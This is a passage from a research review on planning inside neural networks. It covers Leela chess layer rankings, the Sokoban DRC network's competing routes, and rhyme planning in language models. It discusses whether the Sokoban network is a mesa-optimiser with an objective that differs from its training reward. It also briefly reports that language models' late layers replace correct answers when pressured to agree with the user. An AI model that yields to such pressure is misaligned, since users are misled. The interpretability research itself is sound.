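where πℓ(m) is the probability that the layer gives move *m*, *s* is the present position and sₘ is the position after the move. Suppose a layer gives 70 per cent to a move that improves king safety by 10 points and 30 per cent to one that worsens it by 20. Its score for king safety is then 7 − 6 = 1. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

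The researchers then used positions from ordinary games to calculate which direction in the activations would most increase each preference in the final output. They steered along these directions on all 64 squares and tested the effect on puzzles. The best setting reduced the weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats after layer 13. On the 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent, gaining 519 puzzles and losing 129. It also recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles that were not used to choose the setting. Random directions helped much less.

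This is good evidence that making Leela less cautious can restore the correct move, but weaker evidence that caution removed it. In 98.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so almost any push towards aggressive play should help. The same steering also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that Leela had not solved at any layer. These puzzles had no earlier solution to restore, so the steering must do more than remove an override.

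Sandmann and colleagues tested part of this objection by measuring how well each Stockfish concept distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Concepts that distinguished them better also tended to steer better, but the relationship was only moderate. Three of the four safety-related concepts steered better than this relationship predicted. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, steered only slightly better than predicted.

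Steering at layer 2 recovered 240 forgotten puzzles in the larger set but barely changed the correct move's probability in the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain in log odds appeared in the final layer. If steering had simply helped Leela find better moves, the gain should have appeared in earlier layers. A learned preference for safety therefore looks like a major cause, but the researchers haven't identified which parts of the network implement it. They ran the causal tests on only one network, though forgotten puzzles also occur in the other Leela networks they examined.

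The researchers also checked whether training could have taught Leela to prefer the quiet move. Its training target is the result of a search, so they ran that search on every forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the correct move, so training on these positions would have pushed Leela towards the solution. The final layer is still useful overall. In the puzzles that Leela solves, stopping at layer 13 would give the right first move only 76.7 per cent of the time. Forgotten puzzles are by definition the cases in which the last steps did harm, so they are weak evidence of how often those steps help.

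### What a layer's ranking shows

The lens always produces a full ranking, even when the network has computed almost nothing. Before layer 0 in the queen example, it gives 41 per cent to a rook move that plays no part later. A move can therefore rank first at one layer without the network having weighed it against the others, so the rankings aren't necessarily a record of Leela considering one move after another.

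A low rank is just as hard to interpret. *Fork around and find out* (2026), which Litman describes as a first interpretability project, applied the logit lens to Maia 3, a chess network trained to imitate human players. Across 500 positions where a knight could attack the king and queen at once, the knight move's score most often passed a chosen threshold just after the attention step in the sixth of eight layers. Attention lets the knight's landing square receive information about the two pieces under attack. Before that step, a low score may only mean that the network hasn't yet connected the square to those pieces. The threshold was somewhat arbitrary, and the jump in score could reflect knight moves in general, so the result only suggests what the lens measures.

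The lens may also show a future move as a move for the current turn. In the knight puzzle, the rook move to h6 scores highest at layer 12, although it loses if Black plays it immediately and gives mate only after the sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the rook move looks attractive because it threatens the king. The activations on h6 may instead already represent the later mate, and the output stage, which can only score moves for the current turn, may turn them into a high score for moving the rook there now. Nobody has tested this, but it is a risk whenever researchers apply an output stage to activations that contain a plan.

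*Evidence against learned search in a chess-playing neural network* predicts that a network that learns to search will need less stored knowledge, and questions whether this happened in Leela. On that view, the successive rankings could come from increasingly good pattern recognition, with no layer comparing outcomes. The lens cannot rule this out. The attention experiments do show that, in some forgotten puzzles, the correct move had ranked first because of information about a later move, which is more than a passing guess but less than a search.

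In the queen example, someone reading layer 12 would report the mating move with 88 per cent confidence and see almost no sign of the retreat that Leela eventually chose. Leela represented the winning line, used information about it and would have evaluated the resulting position as won, but a late stage favoured a different move. Sandmann and colleagues point to similar reversals in language models, where late layers replace a correct answer when the model is given misleading examples or pressured to agree with the user. Readings from the middle of a network therefore need checking against later stages, including the last feed-forward step.

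## Competing paths in a network that plays Sokoban

Leela chooses each move in a single pass, so researchers can follow its candidate moves only from layer to layer. A recurrent network carries its activations forward in time, so it can keep working on a decision while the input stays the same. The best-studied example plays Sokoban, and researchers have traced the weights that let one route suppress another.

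In Sokoban, a player moves up, down, left or right around a walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull one. A box pushed into a corner that isn't a target is stuck there and can never reach one. A box in a corridor may also cut the player off from part of the board. The harm from a bad push can therefore appear many moves later, when no move can undo it. This makes the game a reasonable test of planning, since a simple rule such as "push the nearest box towards the nearest target" can ruin a level with its first push.

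### The DRC network and its thinking steps

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) introduced a recurrent network called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They trained it by reinforcement learning, which gradually adjusts a network's parameters based on rewards and penalties. The network received rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. "Model-free" means that the researchers didn't give it a simulator of the game or a search program to run.

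DRC(3,3), the version that most later research examines, has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each run is called a tick. A layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. The network updates these numbers with kernels, which are small blocks of weights that it reuses at every position. Its recurrent kernels cover three squares by three, so a square's new value depends mostly on its immediate neighbours. The network also shares a summary of each channel across the whole board, but a detailed route has to spread from square to square.

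After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99 per cent of the standard test levels, compared with 84 per cent for a rival design with a built-in simulation of future moves. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, including whether the network did better with more time. They made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept receiving the same board. These "thinking steps" improved performance by about 5 per cent on a harder set of levels called "medium". A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

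The result shows that the network does something useful with the extra time, but it could be repeatedly correcting a single route rather than comparing several.

### Reading routes from single squares

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC(3,3) and looked for two concepts at every square:

- Agent approach direction: whether the player will step onto the square again, and from which direction it will next do so.
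- Box push direction: whether the player will push a box off the square, and in which direction it will next do so.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The labels came from what the player did during the rest of the level.

The main probes were linear and received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored at one square. Each had 160 parameters, which gave it little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. For comparison, the researchers trained similar probes on the raw board. They scored all the probes by macro F1, which accounts for false alarms and missed cases for each of the five values and weights the values equally. Ordinary accuracy would have been misleading because "never" is the right answer for most squares.

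The probes on the network's activations did far better than those on the raw board, for both concepts and in every layer. Letting the probes also see the surrounding squares helped the raw-board probes a lot but hardly helped the activation probes. The network therefore seems to store each part of a route at the square where the move will happen.

The predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when put together on one board. To see how these routes develop, Bush and colleagues kept the player still for five steps in 1,000 levels, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. The F1 scores improved over those ticks, so the decoded plan more closely matched what the player later did.

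Some of the decoded routes disappear before the player moves along them. In one handmade level, the first plan sends a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This short route is impossible because the box would block the player from reaching the side the player needs to push from. Over the following ticks, a longer route replaces it. In another level, for three ticks, the network plans to send two boxes to the same target, although one of the boxes can't reach any other target. By the fifth tick, it plans to send the other box to a different target.

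These routes are unlikely to come only from the probe's own uncertainty. A probe that reads one square can't trace a corridor. The routes also changed while the board stayed the same, so the network must have computed something that altered the prediction. But these are selected examples from handmade levels, so they don't show how often the network drops a route because it has detected a problem.

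### Making the player take the longer route

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could walk by a short path or a long one, and another 200 in which it could push a box by a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the network chose the short option. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route, and its direction for the first move on the long route at the square where that move would happen. They counted the intervention as a success only if the player then solved the level by the long route.

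| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes produced changes of similar size but were much less reliable than the trained probes. For the player's path at layer 3, the standard deviation across five random probes was 37.9 percentage points, so some random changes were probably quite effective.

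The researchers specified only one move of the long route, and the network produced the rest. In the examples they show, the decoded plan also changed to the long route. This is strong evidence that the network uses the information the probes decode. It is weaker evidence that the long route was already a candidate, because the researchers also suppressed the short route at every step. The network might have constructed the long route only after the suppression began.

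### Pacing before the first push

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained another DRC(3,3) and noticed that the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. Every step reduces the reward, so this looks like a mistake. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, and most began within the first five steps. In a later talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues reported a median starting step of 4 and a mean of 8.3.

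The researchers suspected that the network had learned to pace because pacing gives it more time to compute. At the start of a cycle, the F1 score for box directions averaged 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent at matching moments outside cycles. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 outside them. So the player tends to pace when the plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it paces.

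Taufeeque and colleagues then gave the network extra time to think. Six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. When they replaced a cycle with an equal number of thinking steps, the player followed its original path for at least 30 steps afterwards in at least 60 per cent of levels. They also trained networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As that penalty shrank, the networks stood still more, but the total time spent in cycles and pauses stayed roughly constant. Some cycles may be accidental, but most seem to give the network time to finish a plan.

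Extra thinking time mainly helps by preventing early mistakes. In the levels that the network could solve only with six thinking steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

At this stage, the researchers concluded with low confidence that the network was not searching, meaning that it did not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. They had seen plans change, but found no evidence that the network represented several plans at the same time. They also trained a probe to find each plan's value, without success. The thinking time a level needed didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

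### How the network builds a route

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues returned to the same network and inspected all 96 of its channels. They found 59 "path channels", which directly represent parts of routes. Of these, 20 represent box movements, 10 represent the player's movements and 29 combine several directions. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means that the player will push any box there to the right.

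Some path channels represent moves within roughly the next ten steps, and others represent moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel represents the second box's push until the first box's push is finished, and then a short-term channel represents it.

The researchers examined the kernels connecting these channels and found the following procedure:

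1. Kernels that read the board raise values in the path channels near boxes and targets. They mark possible first pushes away from a box and possible last pushes onto a target.
2. Other kernels copy high values from square to square. Some extend a route forwards from a box and others extend it backwards from a target, so the two parts can meet. Separate kernels add turns, but their weights are smaller, so a route tends to continue straight until something blocks it.
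3. Targets, boxes and walls contribute negative values that stop a route from spreading past them.
4. If a route runs into a wall, the same extension kernels spread the negative value back along it. The last few squares of the route weaken, and an alternative from an earlier junction can become stronger.
5. Where several directions are active at one square, the short-term box channels inhibit one another. The strongest direction suppresses the rest, an arrangement known as winner-takes-all.
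6. The player's channels copy the box route, shifted to the squares where the player has to stand. Further channels extract the next move from this plan.

These kernels contain part of a model of the game. They encode which square a push leads to and which moves a wall prevents, although the network learned this from rewards.

The pruning step is unusual because it doesn't require a separate mechanism for undoing a route. In a 20-by-20 test level, the part of the plan growing backwards from the target reaches a junction, goes straight on, turns and runs into a wall. The negative value at the wall then spreads back along the route and weakens the chosen direction at the junction. The other direction becomes active and leads to a correct route.

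Taufeeque and colleagues checked this by forcing the values on the wall squares near the dead end to be positive. The route no longer weakened, and the network planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated the intervention in cases from 512 levels where part of a route suddenly faded next to a negative value. It prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. In short-term channels, a square's value can also become negative because another direction is suppressing it, so the short-term cases probably include competition as well as pruning.

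The procedure also explains a failure on large boards. The network trained on 10-by-10 boards, and its path values fade as a route gets longer. On a zigzag level, it fails once the board is larger than 15 by 15. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that update and maintain these values by 1.2, the network solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the researchers derived the change from it and did not retrain the network.

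### Two equally good paths, tick by tick

Winner-takes-all selection is easiest to see when two routes are equally good. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues built, a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. The table shows the network's activations over time, with steps and ticks numbered from 0.

| Time | What happens in the path channels |
|---|---|
| Step 0, tick 1 | The beginnings and ends of both routes are already active. At the box's square, "down" and "right" have similar values. |
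| Step 0, tick 2 to step 1, tick 1 | Extension kernels lengthen both routes from the box and the target, while turn kernels take them around the corners. |
| Step 1, tick 2 | At the box's square, "down" suppresses "right". |
| Until step 2, tick 1 | The extension kernels carry the result along the squares and strengthen the down-then-right route. |

Nothing about the level makes "down" the better choice. It wins because the "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more than the "right" channels do.

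A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how such a small difference can decide the outcome. Suppose "down" and "right" both start at 0.50. At each update, "down" becomes 1.6 times its old value minus the old value of "right", and "right" becomes 1.5 times its old value minus the old value of "down". Unlike this calculation, the real network limits how large the values can become.

| Update | Down | Right | Down, no inhibition | Right, no inhibition |
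|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 1.28 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.29 | −0.12 | 2.05 | 1.69 |

With inhibition, "right" is negative after three updates. Without it, both directions remain active.

The researchers saw the same difference in the real network. When they set the kernels connecting the "down" and "right" box channels to zero, both complete routes stayed active. This is the clearest evidence of competing options in the Sokoban research, because the alternative was present before the choice and the network needed a particular set of weights to remove it. The experiment didn't use a probe trained on the player's later behaviour, so a probe's uncertainty can't explain the result.

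This is still a single level designed to produce a tie. But Taufeeque and colleagues also examined four other networks trained from different random starting points, and most had a similar pattern of inhibition. In the main network, this pattern appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

### Why the channels worked better than the probes

To test whether the path channels store the plan, the researchers repeatedly set a channel's previous value to zero and let the network recompute the channel from the current board and the other channels. This erases what the channel has stored but keeps whatever the network can compute immediately.

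Erasing all 59 path channels this way reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Part of this difference could come from erasing more channels, so the researchers also erased 37 path channels chosen at random. The solve rate still fell by 41.3 per cent. The path channels evidently store most of the plan, although the other channels matter too.

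The researchers also edited channels to make the player take a different action, and compared the success rates of these edits with those of the 2024 probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pass the next action to the output | 99.7% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Box probe | 82.5% |
| Player path channels | 53.2% |
| Player probe | 20.7% |

The advantage of the channels is small for boxes, where the margins of error overlap, but much larger for the player's movements. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to probes learning to give weight to any channel that helps predict the future, whether or not the network uses that channel to choose an action.

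Suppose one channel drives the next push and a second channel is active at the same times but has no effect on the push. Both help predict the push, so the probe may weight them equally. When researchers shift the activations along the probe's direction, half of the change then goes to the second channel, where it does nothing to the push. The probe can therefore predict the plan accurately without reliably showing where the network stores it.

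Bush and colleagues redirected the player in 98.8 per cent of their levels, while the figure in the later tests was only 20.7 per cent. The later figure is lower partly because those tests included moments when the player was pushing a box, and the channels for the player's own path have little effect at those moments. Bush and colleagues used levels in which the player first had to walk to the boxes, and they changed activations along a whole path. Their figure is for steering a walking player in simple levels, while the later one is for changing single actions in difficult levels.

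### Search or a race between routes

Sokoban provides stronger evidence of search than chess does, because researchers can see competing routes form and identify the weights that remove one of them. It is less clear whether the network evaluates the outcomes of those routes, as a search would.

The network stores each push at its own square and overlays parts of several plans on the current board. These parts can contradict one another, as when two boxes have the same target for several ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues found no representation of a possible future position as a unit, such as the whole board after a certain box has moved, which a conventional search program would have.

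The kernels do predict some consequences, such as a collision with a wall. But in the corridor example, the route failed because the player couldn't get behind the box. The mechanism for walls doesn't explain how the network detected that problem, so an important part of how it evaluates routes is still unknown.

A path's strength partly acts as its value. Targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network usually chooses the stronger of two conflicting paths. This could explain why the value probe failed in 2024. However, path strength doesn't fall to reflect the reward the player loses with each step.

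The preference for short routes comes from timing. Extension kernels move a route forward by about one square at a time, so a short route usually connects a box to a target before a long one does. Winner-takes-all inhibition then suppresses the slower route.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this with two routes, of lengths 13 and 7. They set the network's starting activations so that both routes were partly built, with two squares left to cover. Both reached the target, but the longer route arrived with a higher activation, and the network chose it. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. Its choice depended on how soon and how strongly a route connected, not on the route's total length.

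This doesn't rule out search. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, doesn't need to compare the lengths of finished routes either. It explores all routes at the same rate and can take the first one to reach the goal, which is the shortest if every step counts the same. The Sokoban network does something similar, but a bias towards one direction or an unusual starting state can change which route it chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues also report that moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent reason, and they can't explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes.

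I think this is a rough form of search. The network develops several partial routes, removes some that fail and chooses among the rest. But it has no general method of scoring a completed plan, and the experiments don't show that it compares the full consequences of different plans.

### Whether the network is a learned optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues make the stronger claim that their network settles whether a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, can exist in a system that acts in an environment. In their talk, they call the network a "concrete example" of one, but describe what they found more cautiously as "sort of a value function".

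A learned optimiser needs both a search and an internal objective. The evidence for the search is fairly good. As evidence for the objective, the researchers cite the path values, which rise at targets and fall at obstacles. They also say the network likely estimates its future reward by counting active squares in the path channels.

The network builds and discards routes on boards it has never seen, so it does more than follow a fixed sequence of moves. When Bush and colleagues removed the player from some levels, the network still formed routes between boxes and targets. This fits either an internal objective of connecting the two or a routine that runs whenever boxes and targets are present, without representing why the connection is useful. In some of these levels the network later lost the plan, which neither explanation predicts.

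The researchers argue that the learned objective differs from the training reward, because path strength ignores the penalty for each step. The difference is real but mild, much smaller than in the red-door maze of Hubinger and colleagues. The timing of the extension kernels usually produces short routes anyway, and the researchers had to set the starting activations themselves to make the network prefer the longer route.

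I would call the network a learned optimiser under a broad definition, but a strict definition requires a separately represented objective, and the evidence for one is too weak. A more convincing experiment would train the network on levels where every target shares an accidental feature, such as being beside a wall. Researchers could then test it on levels where the targets are away from walls, and see whether the backward routes begin at the targets or at empty squares beside walls. If they began at the empty squares, researchers could detect the wrong objective in the path channels before the player pushed a box.

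## Candidate rhyme words in language models

The chess and Sokoban networks choose from a short list of legal moves, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of more than 100,000 and can't revise what it has written. To find out whether it represents options for a later word, researchers need a case in which only a few words will fit. Rhyming verse works because the last word of a line has to rhyme with the line before. A model could write most of the line without preparing for the rhyme and find a suitable word at the end, which researchers call improvisation. Or it could represent possible last words before it starts the line, then write towards one of them.

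### "Rabbit" and "habit"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To trace where "rabbit" came from, the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce the output of a model's feed-forward layers, so it can replace them. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features activated which others to produce a given word. The graph describes the substitute network and can be wrong about Haiku, so they tested its predictions by changing Haiku's own activations.

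The graph traces the rhyme word back to the line break between the two lines, which the model treats as a separate token. Features on the word "it" activate features for the rhyme sound, and these activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model has written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and features for the meaning combining at the end of the second line.

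In one test, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and it changed the last word of the line only when they did it at the line break.

The researchers also studied the words leading up to the rhyme. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features activate features for comparisons, which make "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the middle of the line changed to suit the other candidate, "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The representation of the last word therefore affects which words the model writes before it.

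In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", in 70 per cent of cases. The injected word could override the rhyme. After a first line about a bot named Claude, injecting "green" produced "who tried to be helpful and green". Injecting "rabbit" into another poem produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

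The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, they couldn't tell whether the dictionary lacked the right features or the model wasn't planning. They also report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes. The rabbit couplet is therefore good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but it is little help in estimating how often Haiku does so.

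### Forward and backward planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines two conditions based on these observations. A model plans forward if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to write that word at some point after the next token. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to write words that prepare for the planned one.

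A model can meet the first condition without the second. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But it would have written "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation didn't influence the word between "Texas" and "Austin".

Hanna and Ameisen's main test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word has to be "a" or "an", depending on the noun after it. A model that writes "an" because it already represents "accountant" is planning both forward and backward, although only by one word. They ran the test on five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

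| Model size | Correct when "a" is right | Correct when "an" is right | Features for the planned noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Over 80% | Never, because they always write "a" | Seldom active |
| 4B and 8B | Over 80% | In between, rising with size | Far fewer active in failures than in successes |
| 14B | Over 80% | Over 80% | Many active in successes and failures |

The smaller models failed even though they could work out the answer. In a similar task with "is" and "are", models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out how many dogs remained but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

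To check that the noun features affect the article, the researchers set them to zero in sentences the models got right. This made "an" less likely where it was correct. In sentences the models got wrong, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying random features didn't help. Neither change to the noun features had much effect on "a", which the models write by default.

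Most of the "accountant" features' effect on the score of "an" must pass through other features, such as those that promote "an", because the effect became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed. The link is also fairly specific to its context. Steering with the noun features often made a model write the noun but seldom made it write the article.

### A rhyme sound in Qwen-3

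The accountant comes directly after "an", while a rhyme may be a whole line away. Hanna and Ameisen therefore had the same models complete 985 couplets. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60 per cent of the time, and its features suggested a different procedure from Haiku's:

1. At the end of the first line, features represent the rhyme sound, with separate ones for the vowel and the final consonant.
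2. The model starts the second line with little sign of planning.
3. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line ending cause attention heads to look back at the end of the first line.
4. The heads bring the rhyme sound forward, and it raises the scores of words that fit.

To test for forward planning, the researchers weakened the sound features at the end of the first line and strengthened those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. This shows that information at the end of the first line affects the last word of the second.

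To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen took the line a model wrote under steering and the line it had written normally, removed the last word of each, and let the model finish both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared the steered line for that rhyme, it should have reached the rhyme more often from that line, but it did about equally well from both. The researchers concluded that the models lacked strong backward planning in couplets, although the results for the larger models gave slight evidence for it.

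In a small minority of couplets, features for a particular word were active shortly before the model wrote it. A feature for "night", for example, was active before the phrase "in the night". Steering the models with such features in simple children's stories sometimes produced a whole fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". This looks like planning a few words ahead.

### Changing the rhyme in 23 models

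Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a much stronger conclusion, that implicit planning is universal and appears in models with only a billion parameters. They tested 23 models of up to 32B from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, without using a transcoder. To steer a model from one rhyme to another, they calculated

s = 1.5 × (mean activation for lines with the new rhyme − mean activation for lines with the old rhyme)

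and added *s* to the activations at a single token. They chose the layer and position where this worked best.

Steering on the last word of the first line made most models produce the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the original one without steering. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In one couplet, whose first line ended in "wing", the unsteered model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

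The test for backward planning removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Only the remaining words of the second line could then favour the rhyme. Every model chose a word with the right rhyme more often than chance. For lines written under steering, models filled in a word with the new rhyme about as often as they filled in one with the original rhyme for normal lines.

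The Qwen-3 couplet test measured something different, so its result need not contradict this one. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering, so a model could get the rhyme from that line however the second line was worded. Deleting the first line better isolates the effect of the second line's wording. However, a model can pass the deletion test by preparing only the last few words. Anyone who reads "bathed in a golden" might guess "light", whether or not the writer had that word in mind at the start of the line.

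Maar and colleagues' own analysis of Gemma2 9B supports this reading. They found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect word choice only near the end of the second. In four couplets, pasting only these two heads' steered outputs into an unsteered run reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the effect of steering. Models in both studies may prepare the rhyme over a short phrase, which is less planning than Haiku seems to do in the rabbit couplet.

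The studies also differ on how well the smallest models choose between "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues found that steering towards another noun shifted the article in all 23 models. The prompts in that study included a worked example with each article and mostly used easy questions, which may be why even the 1B models did well.

### Rhyme information that most models don't use

Steering at the line break failed in most of the 23 models, but *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that several models store information about the rhyme there and don't seem to use it. This is the clearest case in a language model of information that can be decoded but isn't used.

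The researchers tested 14 models, from 0.6B to 70B parameters, in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Each model completed the second lines of couplets, and they trained linear probes to predict the model's rhyme word from its activations at a single position. The line break comes about eight tokens before the rhyme word on average. In every Gemma-3 model and in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, probes at the line break predicted the rhyme word clearly better than probes at the first token of the new line. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency.

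Next they used activation patching on five pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same first line except for its last word, such as "fright" in one and "fear" in the other. They copied the activations at one position from a source prompt into the other prompt in the pair, and counted how often the completed line rhymed with the source prompt's word. The table gives these rates for patching every layer at that position.

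| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

In the other ten models, patching the line break changed the rhyme at most 7 per cent of the time. Ma and Rui suggest that the probes may succeed because the line-break token attends to the word just before it and picks up the rhyme as a by-product, even if no later token gets the rhyme from there.

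The copy of the rhyme information at the line break in Qwen and Llama may not be entirely unused. When the researchers changed only the line break, the original word was still in place, so a model that used both could have rhymed with that word. A better test would block the second line's attention to the word and check whether the model still rhymes. When Maar and colleagues did this with Gemma3 27B, the model still rhymed if they blocked either the last word or the line break, and failed only if they blocked both. The same test on Qwen and Llama would show whether their copy at the line break can serve as a backup.

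Gemma-3 27B is the exception in Ma and Rui's study. Patching the last word changes the rhyme in the early layers but stops doing so around layer 30, just as patching the line break begins to work. Five attention heads, in layers 28 and 30, carry most of the information from the last word to the line break. Replacing only what these heads had copied from the last word changed the rhyme in 57 per cent of completions, compared with none for randomly chosen heads. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only five pairs of prompts.

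Even here, the experiment shows only that the model moves the rhyme of the first line to a new position, not that it has chosen a word to rhyme with that line.

### Small models and a corrected claim

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) originally reported finding Haiku's planning site in two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. He gave Gemma a four-line poem without its last word and injected a feature for "around" at each token in turn. The probability of "around" rose from about 5 in 100 million to 46 per cent at one position and hardly changed at the others.

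That position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the missing word. A July 2026 revision corrects the claim and adds that steering at the line break does not affect the rhyme in these models. The curve looks like the one for Haiku, but at its peak the model has only the missing word left to produce.

"Prolepsis" is Jacopin's name for early commitment, in which a model settles on an answer in its early layers and no later layer corrects it. "Early" refers to layers within one pass, so a model could commit early in this sense and still improvise its rhymes. The logit lens showed rhyme words in the middle layers of both Gemma and Llama, but they lasted to the output only in Gemma. Jacopin suggested that a model needs more than 16 layers to retain a rhyme, but now calls this a hypothesis, because the two models also differ in training data and design.

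Evidence is mixed on whether later layers preserve a choice made in earlier ones. Injecting a contradictory feature into Gemma's late layers did not change the answer. But in a test of ten couplets, skipping layers 24 and 25 raised the number of rhymes from two to eight. Those layers may normally replace a rhyme with another word, much as Leela's last layers sometimes drop a winning move, but ten couplets are too few to be sure.

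*Planning or Improvisation?*, also by Jacopin, has the models compose a whole line, which is closer to the Haiku experiment. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" at the line break had a strong but very brief effect. The word began the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the line kept the poem's original rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out".

Among lines that didn't contain the injected word, the number ending in its rhyme group fell from 17 to zero. Across all 720 lines, the number rose from 21 to 38, but this total is misleading because it includes lines that repeated the injected word or had already used it at the start.

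The most informative experiment in the study uses patching rather than features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, and copied all the activations at the line break, in every layer, from one poem to the other. The fourth line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4 per cent. The copied activations did differ between the poems, so the line break carries some information about the preceding word, but the model uses little or none of it to choose the rhyme. This test covered only Gemma 2 2B, because Llama didn't rhyme reliably enough.

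### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | Method | Main result for rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features traced back from the finished line | Injecting a word at the line break sets the ending in 70% of cases and changes the words before it |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Features for rhyme sounds | Sounds at the end of the first line affect the ending, with little preparation |
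| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Average difference between rhymes | The last word works across models, the line break clearly in two |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Probes and patching | Several models store the rhyme at the line break, and one clearly uses it there |
| *Planning or Improvisation?* | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Word features, and patching in one model | The line break has no detectable effect on the rhyme |

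The disagreement is partly about what counts as planning. If a first line ends in "wing" and researchers steer the activations on that word towards "-ight", the model may continue as if the line had ended in "night". A model that improvised would do the same, because it would look back at the altered word when it needed a rhyme. Maar and colleagues count this as forward planning, while Ma and Rui describe it as the model looking back at the original word. Their findings at the line break are almost the same, so the claims that planning is universal and that only one model has a planning site at the line break conflict less than they seem to.

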